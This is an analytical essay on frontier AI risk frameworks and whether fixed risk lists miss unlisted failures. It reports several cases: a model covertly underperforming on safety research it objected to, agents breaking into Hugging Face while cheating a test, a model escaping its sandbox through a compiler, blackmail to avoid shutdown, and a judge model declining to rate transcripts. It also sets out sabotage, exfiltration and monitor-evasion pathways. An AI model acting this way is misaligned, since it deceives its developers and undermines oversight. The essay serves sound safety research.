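OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called Astra the company's "most aligned model to date". Two months later, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that Astra had been doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched programming tasks, Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as making models more capable, and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as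 safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

Two of OpenAI's Research Categories come close to describing this. Sandbagging covers a model that behaves differently in tests than in real conditions, but Astra's poor work was not confined to tests. Undermining Safeguards covers deception and sabotage aimed at the safeguards placed on the model itself, but much safety research is only indirectly connected to those safeguards. Whether OpenAI anticipated the problem depends on how broadly these categories are read, so the table records it as nearly named.

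The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work, so the model's apparent reasons also differed somewhat from the ones these categories suggest. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The usual fear is that a model will hide its abilities to avoid restrictions. A model that objects to a task and quietly does it badly misleads its developer in much the same way.

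The alignment tests OpenAI described when it rated Astra mainly measured whether the model respected restrictions and stayed within its authorised tasks. A model can do both and still do its work badly. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem as well, probably because they look for behaviour such as data theft and unauthorised access, and half-hearted research involves neither. Monitoring more of Astra's work with the same monitors would not have helped much, so this was not a gap in coverage like the one in July.

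No known harm resulted, so this failure is well below the severity threshold. But developers rely on models for a growing share of safety research and may use the results to judge whether later models are safe. A gap of six percentage points on programming tasks means that OpenAI can no longer assume its models put equal effort into every task, although it doesn't show that any important result was wrong.

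### Failures that stay hidden

Most of these six cases are public because OpenAI or Anthropic chose to publish an account, and the rest because somebody sued, so they are not a random sample. The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable to Anthropic's report about its own safeguards. Companies missing from the table may have had fewer failures, or may have disclosed fewer.

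Even companies that publish a lot leave things out. Anthropic asked a Claude model to review its August 2026 risk report and published the model's criticisms. One criticism was that the company had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models are aligned. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether that incident was on a list of anticipated failures.

A failure is also more likely to become public if it affects somebody outside the company. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether its data was affected, before learning that its own models were responsible. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the company might have treated the episode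 as a routine security problem.

Early accounts of an incident can also be incomplete. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. A week later it added that the models had also got into four accounts on other services. The missed warnings from May and June did not become public until late August. Someone who classified the incident in July would have seen a failure of coverage but not the failure to respond.

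This selection probably makes the lists look better than they are. A company is most likely to notice a failure it already knows how to look for. A harm that nobody has imagined may be happening without anyone connecting it to a model, so it can't appear in the table. Somebody had thought of nearly all six problems, but this is weak evidence that companies can think of most problems.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because any disasters the frameworks have prevented left no record. The frameworks exist mainly to prevent harms above the severity bar, and none of the six failures is known to have reached it. If Anthropic's classifiers have stopped someone from making a biological weapon, for example, the company would see only a blocked request, which it might not be able to tell from a biology student's question.

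## Does a fixed list draw attention away from other risks?

Critics of safety frameworks often say that a short list of dangers crowds out all the others. This objection combines three claims, and each needs different evidence. The first is that companies spend less on unlisted risks than they would without a list. The second is that people looking for listed dangers fail to notice others. The third is that a company that does well on its listed tests becomes more confident in its models than the tests justify.

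### Money and staff

To show that listing one risk takes money from another, a researcher would need to know what a developer spends on each risk and what it would have spent without the list. Budgets from before and after a change to the list would help. For example, it would be good evidence if OpenAI's spending on persuasion fell sharply after it dropped that category in April 2025 while its spending on other unlisted risks held steady. No developer appears to publish such figures.

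The claim also assumes that the safety budget is fixed. If a list leads executives to fund biological tests with money they would otherwise have spent on marketing, work on unlisted risks loses nothing. A virologist who stopped testing for weapons risks also wouldn't start studying emotional dependence on chatbots. Work on listed risks probably takes more from work on unlisted ones when both need the same resources, such as computing power, engineers who build monitoring systems, and the few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

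Companies do sometimes spend a lot on unlisted risks. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomised trial of how chatbot use affects loneliness and emotional dependence, neither of which OpenAI has ever made a Tracked Category. The trial had 981 participants, more than six times as many as the laboratory trial of novices attempting biology, though a trial done at home is presumably much cheaper per person.

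### Noticing other dangers

People searching for one thing can miss another that is clearly visible. In 2013 the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Each radiologist had one task, but a company can ask some of its staff to test for the risks on its list and others to look for anything odd.

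A developer could run a similar experiment by planting equally serious faults in its records, some of them on its list and some not, and comparing how many of each its reviewers find. Without such an experiment, the evidence comes from individual cases. OpenAI's sycophantic update is one of the clearest, because the company gave good test results more weight than its expert testers' unease.

Companies' safety documents provide another case. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is about harmful aims that arise while people are using a model and then spread through the deployment. Redwood found no discussion of this in the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 or Meta's Muse Spark, though it thought Meta had assessed loss of control notably better than the others. Anthropic did analyse the problem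 for its Mythos model, but Redwood thought the analysis seemed ad hoc.

The danger is plausible, since OpenAI's models adopted goals from one another during the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But it's hard to attribute the omission to the lists, because OpenAI's loss-of-control category is broad enough to include this danger, and a company with no list might have overlooked it too.

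### False assurance

There is better evidence for false assurance, because companies now publish overall risk ratings and sometimes have to correct them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one of the four break-ins by Claude models took place in January, but the company didn't discover it until August. So Anthropic was still rating the risk as "very low" after an incident of the kind that later made it less confident.

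This doesn't prove that the list caused the overconfidence. Anthropic also had to correct its February rating for biological weapons, a danger it had listed from the start, because its filters weren't running on contractors' platforms. A company can be falsely reassured about a listed risk if nobody checks the safeguards, and a longer list wouldn't prevent that. Showing that passing listed tests hides unlisted risks would require a case in which a company released a model because of good results on its list and an unlisted harm followed. The sycophantic update fits that description, although its good results came mostly from ordinary quality tests rather than from OpenAI's framework.

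### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains an unusually explicit argument that a list is long enough. The argument concerns an AI model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic names eight pathways by which this could lead to catastrophe:

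1. The model quietly puts less effort into safety research in general.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It hides flaws in code that would help future misaligned models.
4. It poisons the data used to train future models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates independently.
6. It keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company.
7. It undermines research at other major AI developers.
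8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Anthropic defines the total risk as the expected catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from misaligned behaviour by two models, Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. It then divides this total into three parts:

Total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose

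Most of the argument is about the eight pathways. Anthropic considers known misalignment, which it has reason to think exists, separately from unknown misalignment. It calls unknown misalignment "pervasive" if it would appear in many situations, so that testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in circumstances that tests might not reproduce. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

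| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No separate claim | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | No separate claim | Low, after allowing for probability | Low |

Since each row contains at least one small number, Anthropic concludes that the risk through the eight pathways is very low. This conclusion depends heavily on an earlier claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic has seen no catastrophic plotting, but without that claim, this would be weak evidence that there is none.

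Anthropic addresses the other pathways in section 2.13, "Threat modeling is sufficient". It says it thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found these eight plausible pathways. It argues that each is unlikely, or that staff would detect the problem and stop it in time. Anthropic infers that the risk through any remaining pathway is low.

This step matters because the total risk is the sum of the risk through the eight pathways and the risk through all others. Suppose the first were 1 in 100,000 and the second were 1 in 1,000. Eliminating the first would reduce the total by only about 1%. The total can't be lower than the risk through the pathways nobody has examined, however good the evidence on the eight is.

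Anthropic gives this step about two pages, compared with about twelve for its claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The four headings in the report's limitations section are about stronger covert capabilities, sudden changes as models grow, models that recognise tests, and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find than expected, but none is about a missing pathway.

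The list has also changed over time. Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 covered eight pathways, and its April report on Mythos Preview covered six. Both also had a section on other pathways. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) included leaks intended to sabotage the developer, which aren't on the August list. The number eight therefore depends on judgement, but the August list isn't necessarily missing anything important, since a company can merge two pathways or drop a minor one.

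### Can eight examples rule out a ninth?

Mowshowitz rejects the sufficiency claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He thinks the list is useful and even necessary, but he doesn't think ruling out these eight pathways rules out everything else. He draws a comparison with a "held out test set" in machine learning, a set of examples the model didn't see in training. Researchers use one because a model can do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then worked out how to deal with each, so its success on them is weak evidence of how it would handle a pathway it hadn't prepared for.

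Mowshowitz also objects to the kind of harm on the list. Anthropic's threat model covers damage that a model does on purpose, and explicitly excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. He thinks some of the eight pathways require almost cartoonish villainy, whereas the damage at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in was mostly incidental. Models trying to cheat on their tasks corrupted OpenAI's training process without any plan to sabotage safety research.

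The list also affects monitoring. Anthropic monitors for deception of users, weakened security, deliberate sabotage, attempts to avoid observation, and anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. The first four categories are broad and would catch many problems that aren't on the list. Mowshowitz would add a category for anything the monitor can't explain, since an unexplained event may be the first sign of a problem nobody has thought of.

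Anthropic's best reply is that several of its arguments apply to every pathway. If a model can't carry out a long plan without revealing it in its written reasoning, it will struggle with a ninth pathway that requires long, secret work as much as with the first eight. Mowshowitz himself thinks the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now.

But the reply has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic wrote in the pilot report that such general points were not "sufficient on their own", so it examined the pathways individually. It can't do that for a pathway nobody has listed, which leaves only the general points. Second, harm can go unnoticed even without concealment. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins by Claude models, yet it took about seven months to discover the one from January.

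Later events can serve as a small held-out test of the list. Mowshowitz recognised the eight pathways from earlier reports, so Anthropic chose them before anyone had reported Astra's poor work on safety research. That poor work closely matches the first pathway. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't match any pathway well, because the models broke in mainly to cheat on a test. Two events are too few to judge the list by, and neither contradicts a claim about catastrophic risk, because neither was catastrophic.

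Outsiders have barely tested the sufficiency claim. METR staff reviewed this part of the report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version. Reviewers who see only the report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't search the company's records for evidence of a ninth pathway. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

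Anthropic doesn't rely entirely on the claim either. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", although he agrees that near-term catastrophe is unlikely. Neither rating has a strict definition, so it's hard to tell how far apart they are.

### Do other companies search beyond their lists?

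Most companies haven't argued that their lists of risks are sufficient, and they have promised very little about looking for others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Scores for finding unknown risks were near zero, mainly because companies lacked commitments to open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed set of harms in mind.

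A shift of attention from unlisted risks to listed ones does not by itself explain this, because the companies also did poorly on the listed risks. Their frameworks are vague about nearly everything. The median score was 16% for identifying risks, 17% for analysing them, 21% for treating them and 20% for governance. Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept.

The scores are also limited as evidence of what companies do, because they measure written commitments. A company that searches hard for new risks without promising to would get no credit, and OpenAI's removal of its "unknown unknowns" workstream from its framework doesn't show that the work stopped. The standard is demanding too, since it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The assessment took it from an earlier proposal that Siméon Campos, one of the assessment's researchers, co-wrote.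 But a company could score 47%, about three times the median, by adopting the best practice of its competitors on every criterion for identifying risks.

### Harms that no single model causes

Open-ended red teaming would still miss harms that don't come from any one model. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe the most extreme of these in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do more of this work more cheaply, competition will push each organisation to replace people. Organisations that no longer need people will then have less reason to serve them.

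Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on influencing laws, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can more easily ignore its voters. Some oil-rich states already depend little on taxing their citizens and are less responsive to them. In the worst case, people would permanently lose the power to change course, even if no model had disobeyed anyone or helped build a weapon.

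OpenAI's criteria accept slow harms that nobody can reverse, but this scenario fails them because OpenAI couldn't measure it. A test of one model can't show how much bargaining power workers will have in ten years. A capability threshold would also accomplish little, because if one company held back its model, its competitors' models would still replace the same workers. Shevlane and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2023 for leaving structural risks off their list.

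This is a good reason to keep gradual disempowerment out of a company's release tests, but it doesn't make the scenario less likely. Kulveit and colleagues rely on theory and historical analogy, and they may underestimate how much power people will keep. Citizens can vote to tax AI profits, and they could use their own AI advisers to defend their interests. Governments and researchers are better placed than AI companies to track whether people are losing power, for example by measuring the share of national income that goes to workers.

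In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. If so, harms such as discrimination, inequality and a weaker press matter more than the catastrophes that companies test for. They also think that testing a model's abilities is often the wrong way to prevent misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and banks are better placed to stop the fraud.

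Adding gradual disempowerment to a framework wouldn't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because they doubt that lists of model capabilities are the right way to manage most risks. They also disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether ordinary institutions can cope. Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen courts, regulators and other defences so that society can respond as problems appear, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that those institutions will gradually stop working on people's behalf.

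Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works better for fraud than for some of the other listed dangers. Email filters can let through some fraudulent messages without disaster, but one missed biological attack could kill thousands. Slow adoption by customers also doesn't prevent accidents inside AI companies, such as when models being tested broke into Hugging Face.

### The case for a fixed list

No organisation can study every risk equally, so a company without a written list will still have priorities, and outsiders won't know what they are. A list at least lets critics see what is missing. Anthropic published the main threat models in its August report, for instance, so Mowshowitz could object that they left out cyberattacks. He also agrees that concrete threat models are helpful.

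A specific duty is easier to enforce than a general one. If a company promises to consider all serious risks, it's hard to prove that the company didn't. OpenAI, by contrast, had to make a public decision about Astra because it had set a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The European Code of Practice includes a duty to assess four named risks and a general duty to search for others, but the general duty is much harder to enforce.

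Safeguards for one danger often help with another. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) reviews five practices that developers use against both weapons and cyberattacks: filtering training data, training models to behave safely, monitoring use, controlling access, and testing before release. The security that Anthropic introduced because of biological weapons makes its models harder to steal for any purpose. When Anthropic later found hackers misusing Claude, it built classifiers for hacking as well. Some spending on listed risks therefore also protects against unlisted ones.

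A safeguard built for one danger is easiest to adapt to similar dangers. A filter for hostile requests can be retrained to recognise another kind of hostile request. But it will do little about a chatbot that makes a lonely user more dependent, because the user isn't asking for anything forbidden, and nothing about workers losing their bargaining power.

### Large pipes and small leaks

Nuclear regulators have used lists of imagined accidents for much longer than AI companies have. They require a plant to withstand a set of "design-basis accidents" without endangering the public. For American reactors, the most prominent was the sudden, complete break of one of the largest pipes carrying cooling water to the core. The idea was that a plant able to survive the worst leak should also survive lesser ones. Engineers also had to analyse smaller breaks, but the large break received most of the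 attention in the early 1970s.

In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT completed the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The team traced many possible sequences of failures and estimated how likely each was, instead of starting from the worst accident. It put the chance of a small leak at roughly 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year, about ten times the chance of a large break. Small leaks and routine disturbances, combined with further equipment failures or human error, contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large breaks did.

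A review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty in its numbers. But the panel thought the team was right to draw attention to small leaks and human error, and it found that regulators hadn't adjusted their priorities accordingly.

On 28 March 1979, a small leak led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. After a routine fault, a relief valve opened and failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators thought the valve was shut because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Emergency pumps started automatically, as designed. But the operators had learned to avoid overfilling the system, so when one instrument suggested that it held too much water, they cut back the flow, and about half the core melted.

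President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It found that the equipment failures were much less dramatic than the ones engineers had analysed thoroughly, and that their effects had confused the people in charge. Machines have to respond to a large break because it happens so fast, but a small leak develops slowly enough for people to intervene and make mistakes. The commission also thought that years without serious public harm had turned a belief in the safety of nuclear plants into a conviction, and that the industry had come to equate following the rules with being safe.

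This history partly supports all three claims about crowding out. Regulators prioritised large breaks in their research, operators failed to recognise a leak that didn't look like one, and compliance made the industry overconfident. It also supports the defence of lists. The containment building, designed for a large break, kept most of the radioactive material inside, and the commission expected the physical health effects to be negligible. The emergency pumps would probably have saved the core if the operators had left them running.

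Regulators responded partly by adding to the list. A 1984 rule covered failures of the automatic shutdown system, and a 1988 rule covered a complete loss of alternating-current power. American regulators went further after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when a tsunami disabled the backup power at a Japanese plant. A 2019 rule requires plants to be able to keep the fuel cool and the containment intact after extreme events beyond the design basis. Operators can meet much of this requirement with portable pumps and generators, which are useful whether a flood or an earthquake has cut the power. The rule specifies what has to keep working, so regulators can enforce it without predicting every cause of failure.

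AI developers would find this harder to copy. Engineers know the few functions that keep a reactor safe, but nobody has a similarly short and complete list for an AI model that millions of people use for different purposes. Rasmussen's team could also estimate probabilities from records of real pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable records for imagined catastrophes, and a model may be out of date before they collect any.

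Reactors also have an independent regulator that can order changes, while AI companies still write most of their own thresholds. Reactor accidents happen at a particular place and time, so even a long list of them would be a poor guide to gradual disempowerment.

The comparison is too reassuring in one important respect, because a valve leak is an accident and some AI risks are deliberate. When accidents happen by chance, a list that covers 95% of the likely ones leaves about 5% of the risk. But a terrorist who finds that a model refuses to help with one kind of weapon can ask about another, and a misaligned model that has learned what its monitors look for could avoid those actions. Against such an opponent, the 5% that the list misses could account for most of the remaining risk.

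## How are failures found that no list names?

Some failures that a list leaves out are already happening, so a developer can look for them without imagining them first. It can study how people use its models, have one model probe another, let experts explore freely, or collect incident reports. These methods have all revealed problems that nobody had written a test for, though each still depends on categories that somebody chose beforehand.

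### Sorting a million conversations

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to find patterns in conversations with Claude. Staff couldn't read them all, because people send millions of messages a day, and many are private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how the tool works:

1. **Summarise.** A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
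2. **Cluster.** Software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. **Label.** A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description. Clio then arranges thousands of small groups under broader headings.
4. **Review.** Staff browse the groups on a map, which they can colour by size, growth or safety score.

Nobody supplies a list of topics, so a group can form around a use Anthropic never expected. One large group contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found a network of automated accounts producing spam, which they banned. A filter that reads one conversation at a time would have missed the network because the violation was the coordination between accounts.

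Clio can also reveal errors in existing safeguards. The researchers had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the ratings with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged each group. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right broad heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. It sorts ordinary topics well, but the researchers acknowledge that it may group rare, unusual topics badly. At the same error rate, 60,000 of a million real conversations would end up under the wrong heading, and a hundred conversations about a new harm could easily get lost among them.

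Clio's privacy protections make rare cases even harder to see. In ordinary use, it discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Anthropic lifts this minimum for safety investigations, in which a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and a lone biological attacker might be such a case.

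Clio is better suited to slow, widespread harms. If many people came to depend on Claude for company, staff might notice a growing group of long, personal conversations. But Clio analyses only the conversations, so it couldn't show whether those people had stopped seeing their friends.

### One model probes another

Usage analysis can only find problems after people have started using a model. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for looking for them earlier. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target model tries to use. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, so people know which transcripts to read.

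In a pilot of Petri, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Some models, acting as agents inside fictional organisations, tried to report wrongdoing without being asked. They sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following familiar story patterns more than a consistent wish to prevent harm. Earlier tests of Claude had already shown whistleblowing, but Petri let Anthropic vary the scenario and find out what made the behaviour more likely.

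Audits soon became much larger. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 181 seeds and 362 transcripts per model. Later that year, Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, and scored each session on several dozen dimensions.

A larger audit doesn't help much if the model behaves well only because it has noticed that it is being tested. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. But the more realistic scenarios surrounded each temptation with ordinary material, and some models missed it, so a good score could mean either that a model resisted the temptation or that it never noticed it. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and a newer add-on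 can test a model with the same instructions and supporting software that real users get.

Anthropic has also tested whether its audits work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company openly and mixed them with two that had no such training. The automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs by itself, but a researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts identified all three.

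The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging the scores hid it. If ten transcripts out of 2,100 scored 10 and the rest scored 2, the average would be 2.04. This is a good reason to have people read the worst transcripts. It is weaker evidence that doing so would find unfamiliar failures, because the researcher knew he was looking for sabotage.

Anthropic lists several blind spots in its audit of Mythos 5.1, including very long tasks, impossible tasks, languages other than English, and several models working together. Some of these matter in practice. For example, OpenAI's models had begun cooperating without permission before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic also acknowledges that its evaluations did not catch the break-ins by Claude models.

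Some behaviours are too rare for an audit of 4,100 sessions to find reliably. If a model did something dangerous in one session out of 100,000, an audit of that size would have about a 4% chance of including even one such session. Anthropic considers this an inherent limitation of testing behaviour.

### Experts, tips and near misses

Experts can follow up on an odd answer that no scoring scheme would have flagged. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI writes that some of its testers "probe the model for unexpected or unwanted behavior", and that it uses a network of outside specialists. But a few people can try only a limited number of conversations, and a company may not act on testers' impressions, as happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

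Independent researchers can also add to the known failures. In 2025, tests found that some models acting as agents would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. Most of these are less dramatic than blackmail, so a busy employee might overlook them.

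Sometimes outsiders find a problem while testing for something else. One of Anthropic's partners was evaluating Claude Fable 5.1, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but with more safeguards. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a compiler to read files outside its sandbox. It didn't hide this and altered nothing outside the test, but the flaw it used could in theory have let it run any program. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing without anyone noticing.

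A case like this is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses in American aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers have a reason to report their unintentional mistakes, because the regulator generally doesn't punish them if they do so promptly. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so investigators can spot a dangerous pattern before anyone dies.

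AI has nothing on this scale. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, dates from 2020 and accepts near misses as well as harms. But it relies heavily on news reports, and journalists rarely hear about near misses inside companies. The partner's discovery is public because Anthropic chose to describe it. When Anthropic asked a Claude model to review a draft of its account, the model pointed out that staff had grouped this case with two others. Anthropic replied that it couldn't describe those two without third parties' approval and that it considered them less concerning.

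Outside tips can also reveal failures. The Next Web reports that one in April 2026 led Anthropic to a second failure on the contractors' platforms where its biological filters had not been running.

### How the list comes back

These methods start without a fixed list of dangers, but people still need categories to make sense of the results. How Clio groups conversations depends on the question asked in the first step. If the question is what task the user wanted done, conversations about tax returns will end up together whether the users were cheerful or desperate. To find the desperate ones, somebody has to think of asking about mood. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for unknown risks, but it first selected conversations about politics and voting, so the sample would have missed any new harm outside those subjects.

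Petri needs both seeds and scoring dimensions. Anthropic advises seed writers to brainstorm broadly and draw on real incidents, so the audit covers whatever they can think of. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is more specific, starting from a named behaviour, such as self-preservation, and generating scenarios for it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) similarly gives every known failure its own seed and 1-to-10 scale. That is a sensible way to check whether a repair has worked, but it can't reveal a failure that has no seed.

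The judge can also create gaps by declining to rate transcripts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), researchers asked two models to rate the auditor's behavior in 893 transcripts. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly ones about weapons and hacking, the subjects that frameworks treat as most dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol declined only nine, so using both judges filled most of this gap.

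One partial solution is to score transcripts for anything strange. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods, ranks Petri transcripts by how "concerning" and how "bizarre" the model's behaviour was. In the test with the saboteurs, the researcher found many of the incriminating examples by reading transcripts with high scores for bizarre behaviour. Anthropic also scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance still gets a score for political propaganda. These broad scores work best when a failure looks odd. A judge might give a sycophantic conversation a low score for strangeness because flattery doesn't look odd.

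Incident reports have the same problem, because someone has to define an incident. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" and lists four kinds. Three require actual harm, and the fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The compiler case involved neither harm nor such deception, so a developer probably wouldn't have to report it.

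### Estimating what remains unseen

The Good–Turing rule, which I. J. Good published in 1953 based on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates how much a sample has missed. If a database contains 40 incidents and six of them are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 6/40, or 15%.

Six of the 40 incidents in the database differ in type from all of the other 39, so each of the six would have looked new if the database had held only the others. If the next incident comes from the same source, it should have about a six-in-40 chance of looking new.

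The estimate is rough because there are so few incidents. It also doesn't show how harmful the missing types are or how many there are, since the 15% could be one fairly common type or a hundred rare ones. The estimate depends heavily on how people collect and sort the incidents, as this table shows.

| Change to the database | Incidents that are the only one of their type | Estimated chance that the next is new |
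|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Staff file those six together under "other" | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| Staff treat every incident as its own type | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| A search finds 20 more incidents of the common types | 6 of 60 | 10% |

The rule assumes that the incidents are a random sample and that the next one will come from the same population. AI incidents meet neither condition, because companies choose which ones to publish and one discovery leads people to search for more of the same kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models. Such a search lowers the estimate, as in the last row of the table, even though nobody has learned anything about unknown types.

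Other biases raise the estimate. Journalists prefer new stories to repeats, so a database built from news reports may contain too many one-off incidents. The population of failures also changes with each generation of models, so a record of chatbot failures from 2024 is a poor guide to how teams of agents fail. Since these biases work in different directions, the true chance could be well above or below 15%.

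A developer could get much closer to a random sample by using its own records. It could pick internal agent sessions at random, have reviewers note anything unexpected, and sort the results by a scheme fixed beforehand. The Good–Turing rule would then give a meaningful estimate for the models used in those sessions, though only for failures the reviewers could recognise.

### What reaches the frameworks

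Newly found failures have changed companies' tests and safeguards more than their lists of risks. After the events of summer 2026, Anthropic added scores for sandbox escapes and motivated reasoning to its audit. It also built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now check that the sandbox is sealed and that each task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

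Sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions have become standard scores in Petri, but neither is a Tracked Category at OpenAI. A company can decide to delay a model because of an audit score, but unlike a capability threshold, the score has no published level at which the company has to act.

Anthropic's risk reports have changed more than its policy. The company raised a published risk rating in response to both the contractor platforms and the break-ins, but didn't create a new category for either.

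Few frameworks describe how a discovery could become a listed risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* checked whether companies commit to using the results of expert testing to revise their risk models, and none of the twelve scored above 10%. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that such testing might reveal new risks, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described a process for finding new categories. The assessment predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework. The European Code of Practice provides a formal route, because the duty it imposes to look for other risks covers incidents and near misses.

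## How should a threat model change as evidence arrives?

Most frameworks don't explain how a new trial or incident should change a threat model. Several research groups have proposed writing threat models as calculations, so that anyone can see which number a piece of evidence affects. The results are still rough and are more useful for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

### Putting numbers on a scenario

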